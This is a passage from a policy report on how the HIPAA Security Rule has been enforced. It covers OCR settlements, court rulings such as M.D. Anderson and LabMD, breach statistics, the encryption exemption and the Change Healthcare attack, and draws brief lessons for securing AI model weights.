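| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The caps come from *Recent HIPAA Violation Cases*, a guide by the compliance vendor Accountable. The amounts per violation are HHS's 2024 figures raised by 2.6%, the same increase as the top cap. The three lower caps in the last column are the 2019 figures, not adjusted for inflation.

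The last two columns differ because HHS misread the statute for a decade. Congress had set a separate cap for each level of fault, but HHS applied the highest one, then $1.5 million, to all four. In April 2019 it announced that it would use the lower caps as a matter of "enforcement discretion" and left the regulations unchanged.

HHS can penalise violations going back six years. Before 2019, a hospital that went without a risk analysis for all of that time, with reasonable cause, faced up to $9 million for violating that requirement. Since then, the maximum has been about $600,000, plus inflation. To get a larger penalty, OCR has to prove wilful neglect, meaning a conscious failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty. That is hard to prove against an organisation that weighed a flexible requirement and chose badly, and much easier against one that never did the analysis.

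Few cases end in a formal fine. OCR usually tells the organisation that it is ready to impose one, then offers to settle for a percentage of that amount. In return, the organisation accepts a corrective action plan and years of monitoring by OCR.

### The largest settlements

These are the largest payments in cases that turned mainly on the Security Rule.

| Organisation | Announced | Payment | People affected | Main failures OCR alleged |
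|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem | October 2018 | $16 million | nearly 79 million | Organisation-wide risk analysis, review of system activity, response to incidents, access controls |
| Premera Blue Cross | September 2020 | $6.85 million | 10.4 million | Organisation-wide risk analysis, risk management, audit controls |
| Advocate Health Care | August 2016 | $5.55 million | about 4 million | Risk analysis, physical access to a data centre, contractor agreement |
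| Memorial Healthcare System | February 2017 | $5.5 million | about 115,000 | Control of former users' access, review of system activity |
| Excellus Health Plan | January 2021 | $5.1 million | 9.3 million | Organisation-wide risk analysis, risk management, review of system activity, access controls |
| Montefiore Medical Center | February 2024 | $4.75 million | about 12,500 | Risk analysis, monitoring of system activity |

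Attackers broke into the systems of Anthem, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, by sending fraudulent emails to staff at a subsidiary, and took records between December 2014 and January 2015. OCR alleged that Anthem had never analysed risks across the whole company and that, from early 2014, its access controls had been too weak to stop the attackers.

A lack of expertise is a poor explanation for these cases. Anthem, Premera and Excellus could all afford security departments, yet OCR accused each of them of leaving out the same basic step as a small ambulance service. This shows that money and staff are not enough, though not that large organisations fail as often as small ones, since a breach of millions of records can only happen at an organisation that holds that many.

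Some organisations had identified a risk but not addressed it. Memorial, a Florida hospital group, identified unreviewed access as a risk in several analyses between 2007 and 2012. During part of that time, someone used a former employee's login to read patient records. The University of Rochester Medical Center paid $3 million in 2019 after losing an unencrypted flash drive and a laptop. It had rated its lack of encryption as a high risk, and OCR had advised it after a similar loss in 2010.

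In both cases the organisation's own documents supplied much of the evidence, so an honest risk analysis that nobody acts on can make a settlement more expensive. Omitting the analysis is also risky, because a missing analysis is the violation OCR finds easiest to prove.

### The risk analysis initiative

In October 2024 OCR began numbering its cases about the risk analysis requirement. Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses* describes the risk analysis initiative as an effort to reduce breaches tied to weak or missing analyses. The first case involved the Bryan County Ambulance Authority in Oklahoma, whose only alleged failure was the risk analysis. The table shows selected cases from 2024 and 2025 and the Security Rule payments from 2026 through October.

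| Announced | Organisation | Payment | Failures OCR alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Bryan County Ambulance Authority | $90,000 | Risk analysis |
| August 2025 | BST & Co., an accounting firm | $175,000 | Risk analysis |
| February 2026 | Top of the World Ranch, a treatment centre | $103,000 | Risk analysis |
| March 2026 | MMG Fusion, a software company | $10,000 | Risk analysis, disclosure of patient data, failure to tell clients of the breach |
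| April 2026 | Four organisations hit by ransomware | $1,165,000 in total | Risk analysis in all four cases |
| June 2026 | Spencer Gifts' employee health plans | $450,000 | Risk analysis |
| July 2026 | OSF Healthcare System | $552,250 | Risk analysis, disclosure of patient data, late notice to patients and HHS |
| September 2026 | Ambry Genetics | $700,000 | Risk analysis, ending former workers' access, unique user identifiers |
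| October 2026 | Lehigh Valley Health Network | $800,000 | Risk analysis, review of system activity, disclosure of patient data, late notice to patients and OCR |

BST was the initiative's tenth case (HHS, 2025), and Spencer Gifts was the fourteenth (HHS, 2026). OCR's announcement of the OSF settlement in July gives no initiative number. The official count understates how often OCR alleges this failure. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that all four April settlements cite it, yet the count rose only from 12 to 13 that month (LaMaster and Connelly, 2026). McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* found 16 agreements citing risk analysis between January and August 2025, followed by six months without any.

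The pace has not recovered, and the sums are small. HIPAA Journal's *OCR Fines Four Regulated Entities for HIPAA Violations* (2026) put the year's first six payments at $1,278,000. The four later payments in the table bring the total to about $3.8 million, less than a quarter of what Anthem paid. OCR has been more persistent in enforcing patients' access to their own records, and HHS (2026) counted a fifty-fifth such case in August. Access cases are easier to prove because the investigator needs little more than the dates of the request and the reply.

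Settlement amounts don't match the harm either. After someone stole the data of about 15 million people from MMG Fusion and posted it on the dark web, the company paid $10,000, apparently because it could not afford more, according to JD Supra's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*. Montefiore paid about $380 per affected patient, while Anthem paid about 20 cents.

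Payment also comes years after a breach. OSF found ransomware in its files in April 2021 and settled in July 2026. Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* reports that Ambry discovered its breach in January 2020 and settled more than six and a half years later. In its settlement, OSF had to promise OCR an accurate and thorough risk analysis, which the Security Rule had required of it since 2005.

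### What settlements can and cannot prove

OCR pursues cases where it sees signs of wilful neglect or thinks the facts are serious enough, and it probably also prefers cases it can prove from the file. How often settlements cite a missing risk analysis is therefore weak evidence of how common the failure is. The 2016–2017 audits are better evidence because OCR chose whom to audit at random.

Settlements also do not establish whether an organisation broke the rules. OCR writes of "potential" violations, and MMG admitted no wrongdoing, as Armon and Abrams point out in *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*. An organisation may settle a weak allegation because settling costs less than a hearing. And settlements do not supply the decided cases that, in Kaplow's account, make a vague standard clearer. A hospital that reads all the settlements will learn that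 it must have a risk analysis, but much less about how good the analysis has to be.

Figures from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) also cover cases that ended without payment. OCR closed 797 compliance reviews in 2024, nearly all of them prompted by breach reports. The organisation took corrective action in 670 of them (84%), and OCR found insufficient evidence of a violation in only 44 (6%). By contrast, 51% of investigations that began with a complaint ended with insufficient evidence. Organisations that suffer large breaches nearly always have something to correct, although investigators who know that an attack succeeded will find faults they might otherwise have missed.

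### How many breaches end in a payment

HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* shows that OCR closed 785 breach investigations in 2024. In 12 of them, about 1.5%, the organisation paid a settlement or fine, for a total of $7,813,831.

That share is an estimate, because the cases OCR closes in one year began in several earlier years. Some of the 2024 payments concerned attacks in 2017 and 2018, when OCR received about half as many reports of large breaches, so the share for those years could be nearer 3%. The 2026 record fits the lower estimate. OCR announced ten Security Rule payments in the first ten months of the year, and it has recently received about 700 reports of large breaches a year.

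The 12 payments averaged about $650,000, or about $10,000 per breach when spread over all 785 cases. The imaginary clinic would have to spend $60,000 on a new records system to encrypt its server. If it sees a 5% chance of a large breach in any year, its expected payment to OCR is about $500 a year. The new system would take 120 years to pay for itself in avoided settlements, so the threat of a fine alone would not persuade the clinic to buy it.

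Other costs of a breach are far larger than payments to OCR. Lehigh Valley paid OCR $800,000 over a 2023 attack in which criminals published clinical photographs of patients. It had already agreed to pay about 80 times as much, $65 million, to settle the patients' class action. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, calls the OCR payment relatively light and wonders whether OCR held back because the patients had already won so much. IBM's 2026 survey, which Saul Ewing summarises, put the average cost of a health care breach at $6.64 million, though its sample of 602 organisations across all industries probably includes few small clinics.

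State attorneys general pose an additional, smaller threat. In November 2026, four states settled with a medical transcription company over a breach that affected more than 13 million people. The company had not used multi-factor authentication and, according to New York's attorney general, learned of the theft only when the hackers contacted it. It will pay $300,000, plus another $9.7 million if it fails to make the reforms it promised (Smalley, 2026, *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*). The conditional payment gives the company a strong reason to finish the reforms, whereas OCR's settlements collect most of their money at the start.

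Lawsuits and lost business punish neglected security only when it leads to a breach that comes to light. They are also not a sufficient incentive, because large insurers faced these costs and, according to OCR, still skipped the risk analysis.

### The M.D. Anderson ruling

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center is one of very few organisations to have challenged a Security Rule fine in a federal appeals court, and it won completely. In 2012 a thief took a faculty member's laptop with the records of 29,021 people, and a trainee on the way home lost a USB drive with data on more than 2,000 people. In 2013 a visiting researcher lost another drive with data on nearly 3,600. None of the three devices was encrypted.

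HHS fined M.D. Anderson Cancer Center $1,348,000 for violating the encryption specification and $3 million, or $1.5 million for each of two years, for disclosing patient data without permission, for a total of $4,348,000. An administrative law judge and an appeals board, both within HHS, upheld the fine. After the hospital went to court, HHS conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000. In January 2021, three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the whole fine on what their opinion, *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (Oldham, 2021), called at least four independent grounds.

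The encryption issue depended on the word "a" in the duty to implement "a mechanism" for encryption. The hospital had a policy requiring staff to encrypt portable devices, gave them a tool called an IronKey to do so and trained them to use it. It also had ways to encrypt emails and files. HHS argued that three unencrypted devices proved a violation. The court replied that, on HHS's reading, an organisation would also be in violation if it bought military-grade encryption for a million drives and lost three that the factory had failed to encrypt. The court held that having a mechanism was enough, because the text doesn't specify how effective the mechanism must be or how strictly an organisation must enforce it.

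The hospital had already decided that encryption was reasonable, so the court did not consider its right to decline, and the hospital's win did not depend on the flexibility of the addressable category. HHS lost because of a sentence that is one of the more prescriptive in the rule, since it names a measure, but does not specify how much the measure must cover. "Encrypt every portable device that holds patient data" would have decided the issue in HHS's favor. A requirement that an AI developer have "a mechanism" for encrypting model weights would have the same gap, because the developer could encrypt one copy and leave the others unencrypted.

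HHS may also have charged the wrong violation. When it announced the administrative ruling in 2018, it said the hospital's own risk analyses had rated the lack of device encryption as a high risk, and that the hospital did not begin encrypting devices across the organisation until 2011. That looks like a breach of the duty to reduce known risks to a reasonable level, a more flexible requirement than the encryption specification. HHS did not base the fine on that duty, so the court never considered it.

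The court applied HHS's own definition of disclosure, which covers the "release, transfer, provision of access to, or divulging" of information outside the organisation. The judges read these terms as deliberate acts, and said it made no sense to call a theft a disclosure by the victim. They also held that someone outside the hospital had to receive the information, which HHS admitted it could not prove. When HHS objected that requiring such proof would make the rule hard to enforce, the court told it to raise that in a new rulemaking.

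The other two grounds had nothing to do with how HHS had worded the hospital's duties. The first was unequal treatment. HHS had imposed no penalty on Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, after a burglar stole an unencrypted laptop with the records of more than 33,000 patients from one of its employees. The administrative judge refused to compare the cases, and HHS told the court only that it judged each case on its facts. The court ruled that an agency must treat like cases alike or explain why it has not.

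The remaining ground was that the fine exceeded the statutory cap. The administrative judge had found reasonable cause and no wilful neglect, for which Congress had set a limit of $100,000 a year per requirement. The fine for three years of encryption violations and two years of disclosure violations therefore could not exceed $500,000. The error also affected the rest of the decision, because the judge had disregarded HHS's failure to prove harm to any patient on the ground that the fine was a small fraction of the inflated maximum.

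HHS would therefore have lost the $4.3 million penalty even with a perfectly drafted encryption rule. It also weakened its position by not arguing that its regulations were ambiguous. Courts at that time sometimes deferred to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule, but the judges noted that HHS had not asked for deference.

The ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the law firm WilmerHale expected it to affect OCR everywhere. The firm thought OCR would now find it harder to defend its practice of judging whether an organisation's policies worked and met industry standards, as well as whether they existed. The day after the ruling, HHS announced that Excellus had agreed to pay $5.1 million. No Security Rule settlement since then has exceeded $4.75 million. Fear of appeals could explain this, but so could the lower penalty caps of 2019, and the published record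 is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had a different problem with open wording. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta whose billing manager had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer. This exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people to other users of the network. A security company found the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, the company reported the exposure to the FTC.

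In 2016 the FTC ruled that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice. It ordered the laboratory to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Much like the Security Rule, the order required the laboratory to put someone in charge, assess the risks, choose reasonable safeguards, test them and adjust.

The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated the FTC's order against LabMD in June 2018. It assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but held that the order was unenforceable. Courts punish breaches of such orders with civil penalties or contempt, so an order must tell the company clearly what to do or stop doing. In the court's example, the FTC returns to court and complains that LabMD's programme lacks a measure the order never mentions, and the two sides' experts disagree about whether a reasonable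 programme needs it. The judge would have to find no violation or add the measure to the order after the fact. If the FTC kept coming back, the judge would end up managing the company's security.

The decision concerned an order against one company and did not bar statutes or regulations from requiring reasonable security. HIPAA fines also do not depend on contempt. Still, the difficulty with the two experts arises whenever a regulator must prove that a particular choice of safeguards was unreasonable.

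In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described how the agency had changed its orders since the ruling. The new orders still require a comprehensive programme, but they also name safeguards that address the failures in the complaint, such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for intrusions, patch management and encryption. Outside assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions, and the FTC can approve or replace the assessors every two years. A senior officer has to certify compliance annually. The FTC kept the flexible duty and added specific measures and independent verification. It could choose the measures well because it wrote each order after a failure, for one company whose weaknesses it had already studied, an advantage that regulators writing a general rule don't have.

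### The defence of open wording

In a commentary for TeachPrivacy, the training company through which he works, law professor Daniel Solove agreed with the M.D. Anderson ruling that a failure to encrypt three devices did not prove a violation and that HHS had drafted the specification poorly. But he thought it absurd to let an organisation comply with a mechanism that doesn't work at all. He argued that courts routinely read implied terms into badly written laws, and that this one could have read in "reasonably effective". The court would then have asked whether staff knew about the encryption tool, whether they found it easy to use and whether the hospital had done enough to limit human error. HHS might still have lost on that test, but the hospital would have had to defend the quality of its programme.

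If Solove is right, the wording was vague but usable, and the court chose to read it narrowly. Judges and juries routinely decide what counts as reasonable care in negligence cases. In 2015 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, let the FTC sue the Wyndham hotel group over poor security after hackers had broken in three times. The FTC sued under a statute that bans unfair practices and does not mention cybersecurity. The court held that Wyndham had fair notice because it could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair. Open wording worked there because the alleged failures were gross, as they are in most of OCR's settlements. Such wording protects careless organisations mainly when a company has taken some precautions and the dispute is over whether they were enough.

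Solove was more worried by the demand for equal treatment. OCR received 20,000 to 30,000 complaints a year and imposed or negotiated about 10 to 12 payments, so nearly every organisation it fined could point to another that had paid nothing. He found it hard to see how HHS could impose another fine under the court's reasoning. He suggested smaller penalties for many more organisations, though he doubted that agencies were equipped for it. HHS has continued to impose fines, including $1.19 million on Gulf Coast Pain Consultants in 2024 and $1.5 million on the eyewear company Warby Parker in 2025. The objection applies equally to prescriptive rules, because exact wording would not help OCR explain why it fined one hospital for an unencrypted laptop if it let a hundred others off. A regulator overseeing a handful of frontier developers could treat them alike much more easily.

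The best evidence for flexible wording is how long the text has lasted. HHS wrote the Security Rule in 2003, when ransomware was hardly known, and by July 2026 OCR had used it in 21 ransomware cases, by HHS's count, without changing the requirements. In the Warby Parker case, attackers tried passwords stolen from other websites, a method that a list drawn up in 2003 would probably also have omitted. But in these cases OCR has relied mainly on the risk analysis, one of the few things the rule requires of everyone.

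## What breach reports show

OCR ends very few breach investigations with a fine or settlement. But organisations must report every large breach they discover, and OCR has published those reports since 2009. The reports now cover more than 7,000 incidents and are the closest thing to a measure of results under the Security Rule.

### What organisations have to report

Under the HITECH Act, a provider, insurer or clearinghouse that discovers a breach of "unsecured" health information must write to each affected person within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the organisation must tell HHS at the same time, and if more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also alert the news media. OCR checks each of these reports with the organisation, usually within 14 days, and posts it on a public breach portal. Organisations report smaller breaches to HHS once a year, and the portal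 does not list them. Contractors must tell their clients about breaches, and the clients may have the contractor send the other notices.

The law presumes that any unpermitted access is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The organisation makes that assessment itself, weighing the kind of data, who obtained them, whether that person viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk.

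### What the reports leave out

The missing small breaches matter little for judging defences against hackers. HHS counted 74,299 of them in 2024, against 663 large ones, but the small ones affected only about 340,000 people in total. Only 885 of the small breaches involved hacking, and most were mistakes or snooping, such as test results sent to the wrong patient or employees looking up their relatives.

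Undetected breaches are a bigger gap in the reports. Unlike stealing a laptop, copying a database leaves the original in place, so the victim finds out only by examining its logs or hearing from someone else. The same would be true of copied model weights. In its 2024 investigations, OCR found organisations that never reviewed their logs and others that did so only after an incident. Ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they encrypt files and demand payment, so the reports probably overrepresent ransomware and underrepresent quiet copying.

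The stated causes are imprecise because an organisation can choose only one on the form, and that cause often describes the end result of an attack instead of how it began. Many breaches listed as network server hacking started with a fraudulent email, according to The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication. Several clients may also report the same attack on a shared contractor, which inflates the count.

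Totals for a recent year are unreliable for months. In December 2025 the portal showed that large breaches reported that year had affected 35 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 biggest healthcare data breaches of 2025*. OCR had posted nothing during a 43-day government shutdown that autumn. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* later gave a total of at least 61.6 million people and a 4.3% fall in the number of breaches. By May 2026 the number of breaches counted for 2025 had risen to 770, and The HIPAA Journal (2026) called it a record year. Individual reports change too. The insurer Aflac first reported 22 million people affected and later cut the figure to 13 million, according to Security Magazine.

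Breach reports can increase even if security has not got worse. Hospitals moved from paper to networked records over the same years, so a single intruder could reach far more data. Organisations may also have become better at detecting intrusions and more willing to report them. A hospital that starts reading its logs may find breaches it would previously have missed, so improving its security can make its record look worse.

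### Breaches from 2010 to 2026

Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, analysed 6,468 large breaches reported between October 2009 and October 2024. OCR's form has no category for ransomware, so they searched the descriptions of hacking incidents for signs such as ransom demands, cryptocurrency payments and the names of known gangs. The table uses their figures up to 2023 and counts from HHS and the trade press after that.

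| Year of report | Large breaches | Caused by hacking | Caused by ransomware | People affected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 216 | 4% | 0% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 276 | 11% | 1% | 7.0 |
| 2015 | 269 | 20% | 1% | 112.5 |
| 2017 | 358 | 42% | 16% | 5.3 |
| 2019 | 511 | 61% | 14% | 45.0 |
| 2021 | 715 | 77% | 31% | 60.2 |
| 2023 | 745 | 81% | 22% | 166.5 |
| 2024 | 742 | 81% | 11% (to October) | 242.9 |
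| 2025 | 770 | – | – | at least 61.6 |
| 2026, January to March | 200 | – | – | – |

The 2024 figures for hacking and people affected cover the 663 breaches that occurred that year, because HHS sorts its annual report by date of breach.

Hacking accounts for nearly all the growth. Breaches from other causes numbered 208 in 2010 and 206 in 2020, then fell to 143 in 2023. Hacking became the leading cause in 2017 (McCoy and Perlis, 2018, cited in Jiang et al.). Since 2021 the total has levelled off at between 700 and 770 a year, and the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 had the same number of reports. As of 9 June 2026, the portal listed 173 hacking reports for the year, and the largest breach had affected 3.4 million people (TechTarget, 2026).

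The number of people affected each year is a poor measure of how secure the sector was, because it depends on a few enormous breaches. Anthem accounts for about 79 million of the 112.5 million people affected in 2015, and a single ransomware attack accounts for about 192 million of the 242.9 million in 2024. Without that attack, the 2024 total would have been lower than the 2021 total. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) found that the largest 1% of breaches accounted for 55.5% of the people affected, though its data totals are too low to include the 2024 attack. The median breach affected 3,790 people. For the first half of 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) put the health care total at 20.2 million people, using a wider set of official notices than OCR's.

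Counts of ransomware attacks depend heavily on the method. In *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, Neprash, McGlave, Cross and colleagues (2022) used the portal, news reports and dark-web forums where hackers advertise stolen data to identify 376 attacks on hospitals, clinics and other providers from 2016 to 2021. Jiang and colleagues' yearly figures for the same period add up to 622, but these include insurers and contractors and probably count some attacks on shared contractors several times. The apparent fall in ransomware in 2024 is also uncertain, because OCR had not finished investigating the most recent cases and Jiang and colleagues had to classify those from web searches.

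The reports also offer a rough test of what happens when a flexible duty is extended to new organisations. In 2013 HHS made contractors, previously bound mainly by their contracts with clients, directly liable under the Security Rule. Ignatovski found that contractors were involved in 22.1% of large breaches from 2009 to 2013, 20.9% from 2014 to 2019 and 36.6% from 2020 to 2025. Direct liability did not produce a visible fall. Ignatovski suggests that the change assigned responsibility without specifying enforceable controls, and that OCR rarely penalised contractors. But contractors also held a growing amount of the sector's data, so a steady share of breaches could hide an improvement in how well each contractor protected it.

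### The encryption exemption

Organisations have to report only breaches of "unsecured" information, and Congress told HHS to specify what counts as secured. In April 2009 HHS issued guidance exempting encrypted or destroyed data. For stored data, the encryption must be consistent with a named publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. Other NIST publications cover data in transit. The exemption does not apply if someone has obtained the decryption key, so HHS tells organisations to keep the key on a separate device from the data or in a separate place.

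If a burglar steals a doctor's unencrypted laptop from the imaginary clinic, the clinic must write to several thousand patients, and it faces a listing on the public portal and an OCR investigation. It would not have to notify anyone if the laptop had been encrypted to the NIST standard and the key was safe. The Security Rule lets the clinic decide whether encryption is reasonable, but the exemption from notification sets a fixed technical standard and rewards organisations for meeting it.

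Thefts then became rare in the reports. Ignatovski counted 135 thefts among the 199 large breaches reported in 2010, or 67.8%. HHS counted 16 thefts and two losses among the 663 breaches of 2024, and only nine of the 663 involved data on a laptop. The number of thefts fell as well as their share, so the growth of hacking cannot fully explain the decline.

Breach reports cannot isolate the exemption's effect, because the exemption and the reporting duty began together and there are no comparable figures from before. According to the law firm Hunton's *HHS Issues Information Security Guidance Related to HITECH Act Breach Notice Obligations*, more than 45 state breach laws already exempted encrypted data, so many organisations had a reason to encrypt before 2009. A hospital that loses an encrypted laptop also does not report it, so nobody can use the portal to work out what proportion of lost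 devices were encrypted, or whether the organisations that claimed the exemption had met the standard.

Three other changes could have produced the same trend. One is cloud storage. When doctors read records on a remote server instead of keeping copies on their laptops, a stolen laptop exposes little, even if it is unencrypted. This explanation fits the rest of the data well, since 63% of large breaches in 2024 occurred on network servers and Ignatovski found that the odds of a breach involving a server rose by 29% a year.

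Default encryption is another possible explanation for the trend. As manufacturers began to switch on disk encryption in new laptops and phones, hospitals could have become safer by replacing old equipment. HHS expected this benefit from a flexible rule, but the trend would look the same if the Security Rule had made no difference.

The third explanation is that attackers changed their methods. This accounts for the rise in hacking much better than the fall in thefts, because most laptop thieves want the device rather than its data, and the gangs that broke into hospital networks were different people.

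Paper records could help to separate these explanations. Paper cannot be encrypted, so if thefts of paper records fell as fast as thefts of laptops, encryption was probably not the main cause of the decline. The portal records both the type of breach and the location of the data, so researchers could make the comparison.

The exemption probably helped, since it attached large and certain consequences to losing an unencrypted device. But it did not lead everyone to encrypt, and M.D. Anderson lost its three unencrypted devices when the exemption was already in force. The standards named in the exemption have also aged, though the one for ordinary laptops is still good enough. HHS last reviewed the guidance in July 2013, and the text still describes NIST guidelines for large storage systems as a future plan.

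Disk encryption does not stop hackers who log in with a real password, because the system decrypts the records for them as it would for any employee. The exemption rewarded a measure that worked against the main cause of breaches in 2009, but by 2017 hacking had overtaken that cause. HHS never created a similar reward for a measure against stolen passwords.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse that passes claims and payments between insurers, doctors and pharmacies. It belongs to UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest companies in the United States, and handled about 6% of the country's health care payments. *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024) gives the company's account of the attack, which Witty presented to a Senate committee as UnitedHealth's chief executive.

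On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change Healthcare Citrix portal that gave staff remote access to their work desktops. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, so a username and password were enough. The intruders moved through the company's systems and copied data for nine days. On 21 February they encrypted Change's files with ransomware, and the company cut off outside connections to its data centres to stop the attack from spreading.

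Nebraska has sued Change and its parent companies, and its complaint describes the attack in more detail. The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss* reports the state's allegation that the login belonged to a low-level customer support employee and had been posted in a Telegram group known for selling stolen passwords. The intruder allegedly used it to create administrator accounts. According to the complaint, Change had poorly separated networks and had not isolated its backups, so the attacker could disable both the main systems and the backups, and nobody at Change noticed until files stopped opening. The court has ruled only that the allegations are sufficient for the case to go ahead.

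Witty decided to pay the $22 million ransom to have the data deleted. The gang kept the money and did not pay the partner who had carried out the attack. That partner still had a copy of the data and took it to another gang, which demanded a second payment. Change refused.

Pharmacies could process claims again within about two weeks, but on 1 May Change's payment processing was still at 86% of normal. Many doctors could not submit claims, and some spent their personal savings to keep their practices open. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, the attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, including $2.2 billion for the response and $867 million for business disruption. These figures exclude losses to doctors and patients.

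Change took 17 months to settle on a count of the people affected. In July 2024 it gave OCR a placeholder figure of 500, the minimum for a listing on the portal. HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* lists revisions to 100 million in October 2024, 190 million in January 2025 and 192.7 million in July 2025. The final figure is more than half the population of the United States, though Change could not remove every duplicate. HIPAA's 60-day deadline for notices, one of its most precise requirements, did not prevent delays in notification. Change confirmed in early March 2024 that data had been stolen, but it sent its first notices to clients on 20 June 2024. OCR said that the clients' own 60 days would not start until Change or UnitedHealth gave them the necessary information. The last notification came in October 2025, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's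 *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026).

OCR opened its investigation three weeks after the attack, before Change had reported a breach. It usually takes months to begin, according to the HIPAA Journal's *OCR Opens HIPAA Compliance Investigation of Change Healthcare* (2024). By the end of October 2026, OCR had announced no settlement or fine. That is not unusually slow, since Lehigh Valley's settlement that month concerned an attack in February 2023. In August 2026, two shareholder groups sued UnitedHealth, alleging among other things that it had ignored security lapses before the attack, according to Hughes's *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (2026).

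### Whether a named requirement would have covered the portal

A rule requiring multi-factor authentication on every remote login would clearly have covered the Citrix portal, and Change could not have argued that its size, its costs or its own view of the risk made the measure unreasonable. The stolen password alone would not have been enough to log in, although attackers can sometimes trick staff into approving a login. The rule would not have fixed the poorly separated networks or exposed backups that Nebraska alleges, which made the damage much worse once the intruder was inside.

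A company can fail to put a security measure in place even when a rule requires it. Witty told senators that the company was still trying to understand why the portal lacked multi-factor authentication, according to MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024). That sounds like an oversight, because if UnitedHealth had decided that the measure was unreasonable, as a flexible rule might allow, it should have been able to say so. Similarly, HHS found that an intruder got into a Children's Hospital Colorado email account in 2017 because multi-factor authentication was disabled there. Explicitly requiring the measure would have helped most by making the gap easy to find, because an inspector can test a login page from outside the company without reading its risk analysis or judging its reasons.

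UnitedHealth's losses weaken the theory that organisations neglect security mainly because others bear the harm. The company lost $3.09 billion in a year, nearly 200 times the largest HIPAA settlement, because one portal lacked a common safeguard. The case gives reason to doubt that a frontier developer's interest in protecting its own model would lead it to close every security gap. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, asked Congress for mandatory minimum security standards, with funding and training for institutions such as rural hospitals.

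The existing rule probably covered the portal too. The login gave access to systems full of health information, so the duties of risk analysis and risk management applied to it. HHS regards remote access with a stolen password as a high risk for many regulated entities, and it treats multi-factor authentication as one way to meet the duty to verify users' identities. UnitedHealth could hardly have argued that it couldn't afford this safeguard. But no provision specifically required it for this login, so OCR has to use the company's documents to establish after the breach that it was needed.

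HHS reports that in 2024 OCR's investigators often found that organisations had adopted measures such as multi-factor authentication only after a breach. Multi-factor authentication is also among the fixes that organisations most commonly report after a large breach. Investigators do not see the organisations that adopted it early and kept intruders out, so these cases cannot show how many organisations neglect it. But they are consistent with the prediction that organisations free to choose their security measures will put off cheap, well-known ones until a breach forces them to act.

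OCR has not published Change's risk analysis. If the analysis left out the portal, OCR can bring the kind of case it wins most often. If the analysis listed the portal but nobody acted on it, Change is in the same position as Memorial and the University of Rochester Medical Center, whose own documents were evidence against them.

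## What statistical studies and surveys show

The breach portal records what happened at thousands of organisations, but not what would have happened under a different rule. To estimate that, researchers have compared organisations that faced different laws, bought different security tools, or bought the same tools at different times. Most of their data come from before 2014, when lost and stolen equipment caused far more of the reported breaches than hackers did.

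### Health and finance against other sectors

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) compares flexible and prescriptive rules using 2,107 breaches that US organisations suffered between 2000 and 2010. The first state breach notification law took effect in 2003. By the time most of these laws took effect, health and finance organisations were already under flexible federal rules, HIPAA for health and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 for finance. Organisations in most other sectors had only the state laws.

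Thaw treats the state laws as prescriptive. They require organisations only to notify the people affected, but most exempt an organisation that had encrypted the lost data. Thaw argues that this exemption was in practice a requirement to encrypt.

The breach data came from a database that volunteers at the Open Security Foundation compiled, mainly from news reports and public records requests. Thaw fitted a curve to the monthly counts, concluded that by about the summer of 2008 organisations knew of their duty to report breaches, and measured how fast the counts fell from then to the end of 2010.

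| | Health and finance | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Flexible federal rules and state breach laws | State breach laws only |
| Breaches, 2000–2010 | 810 | 1,297 |
| Change in the monthly count, per month, after mid-2008 | −0.15 | −0.59 |
| Probability of so strong a trend by chance | 12% | 0.002% |
| Estimated breaches a month in the second half of 2008 | 14 | 27 |
| Estimated breaches a month in December 2010 | 10 | 10 |

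The last two rows follow from Thaw's regression lines if the months are numbered from January 2000.

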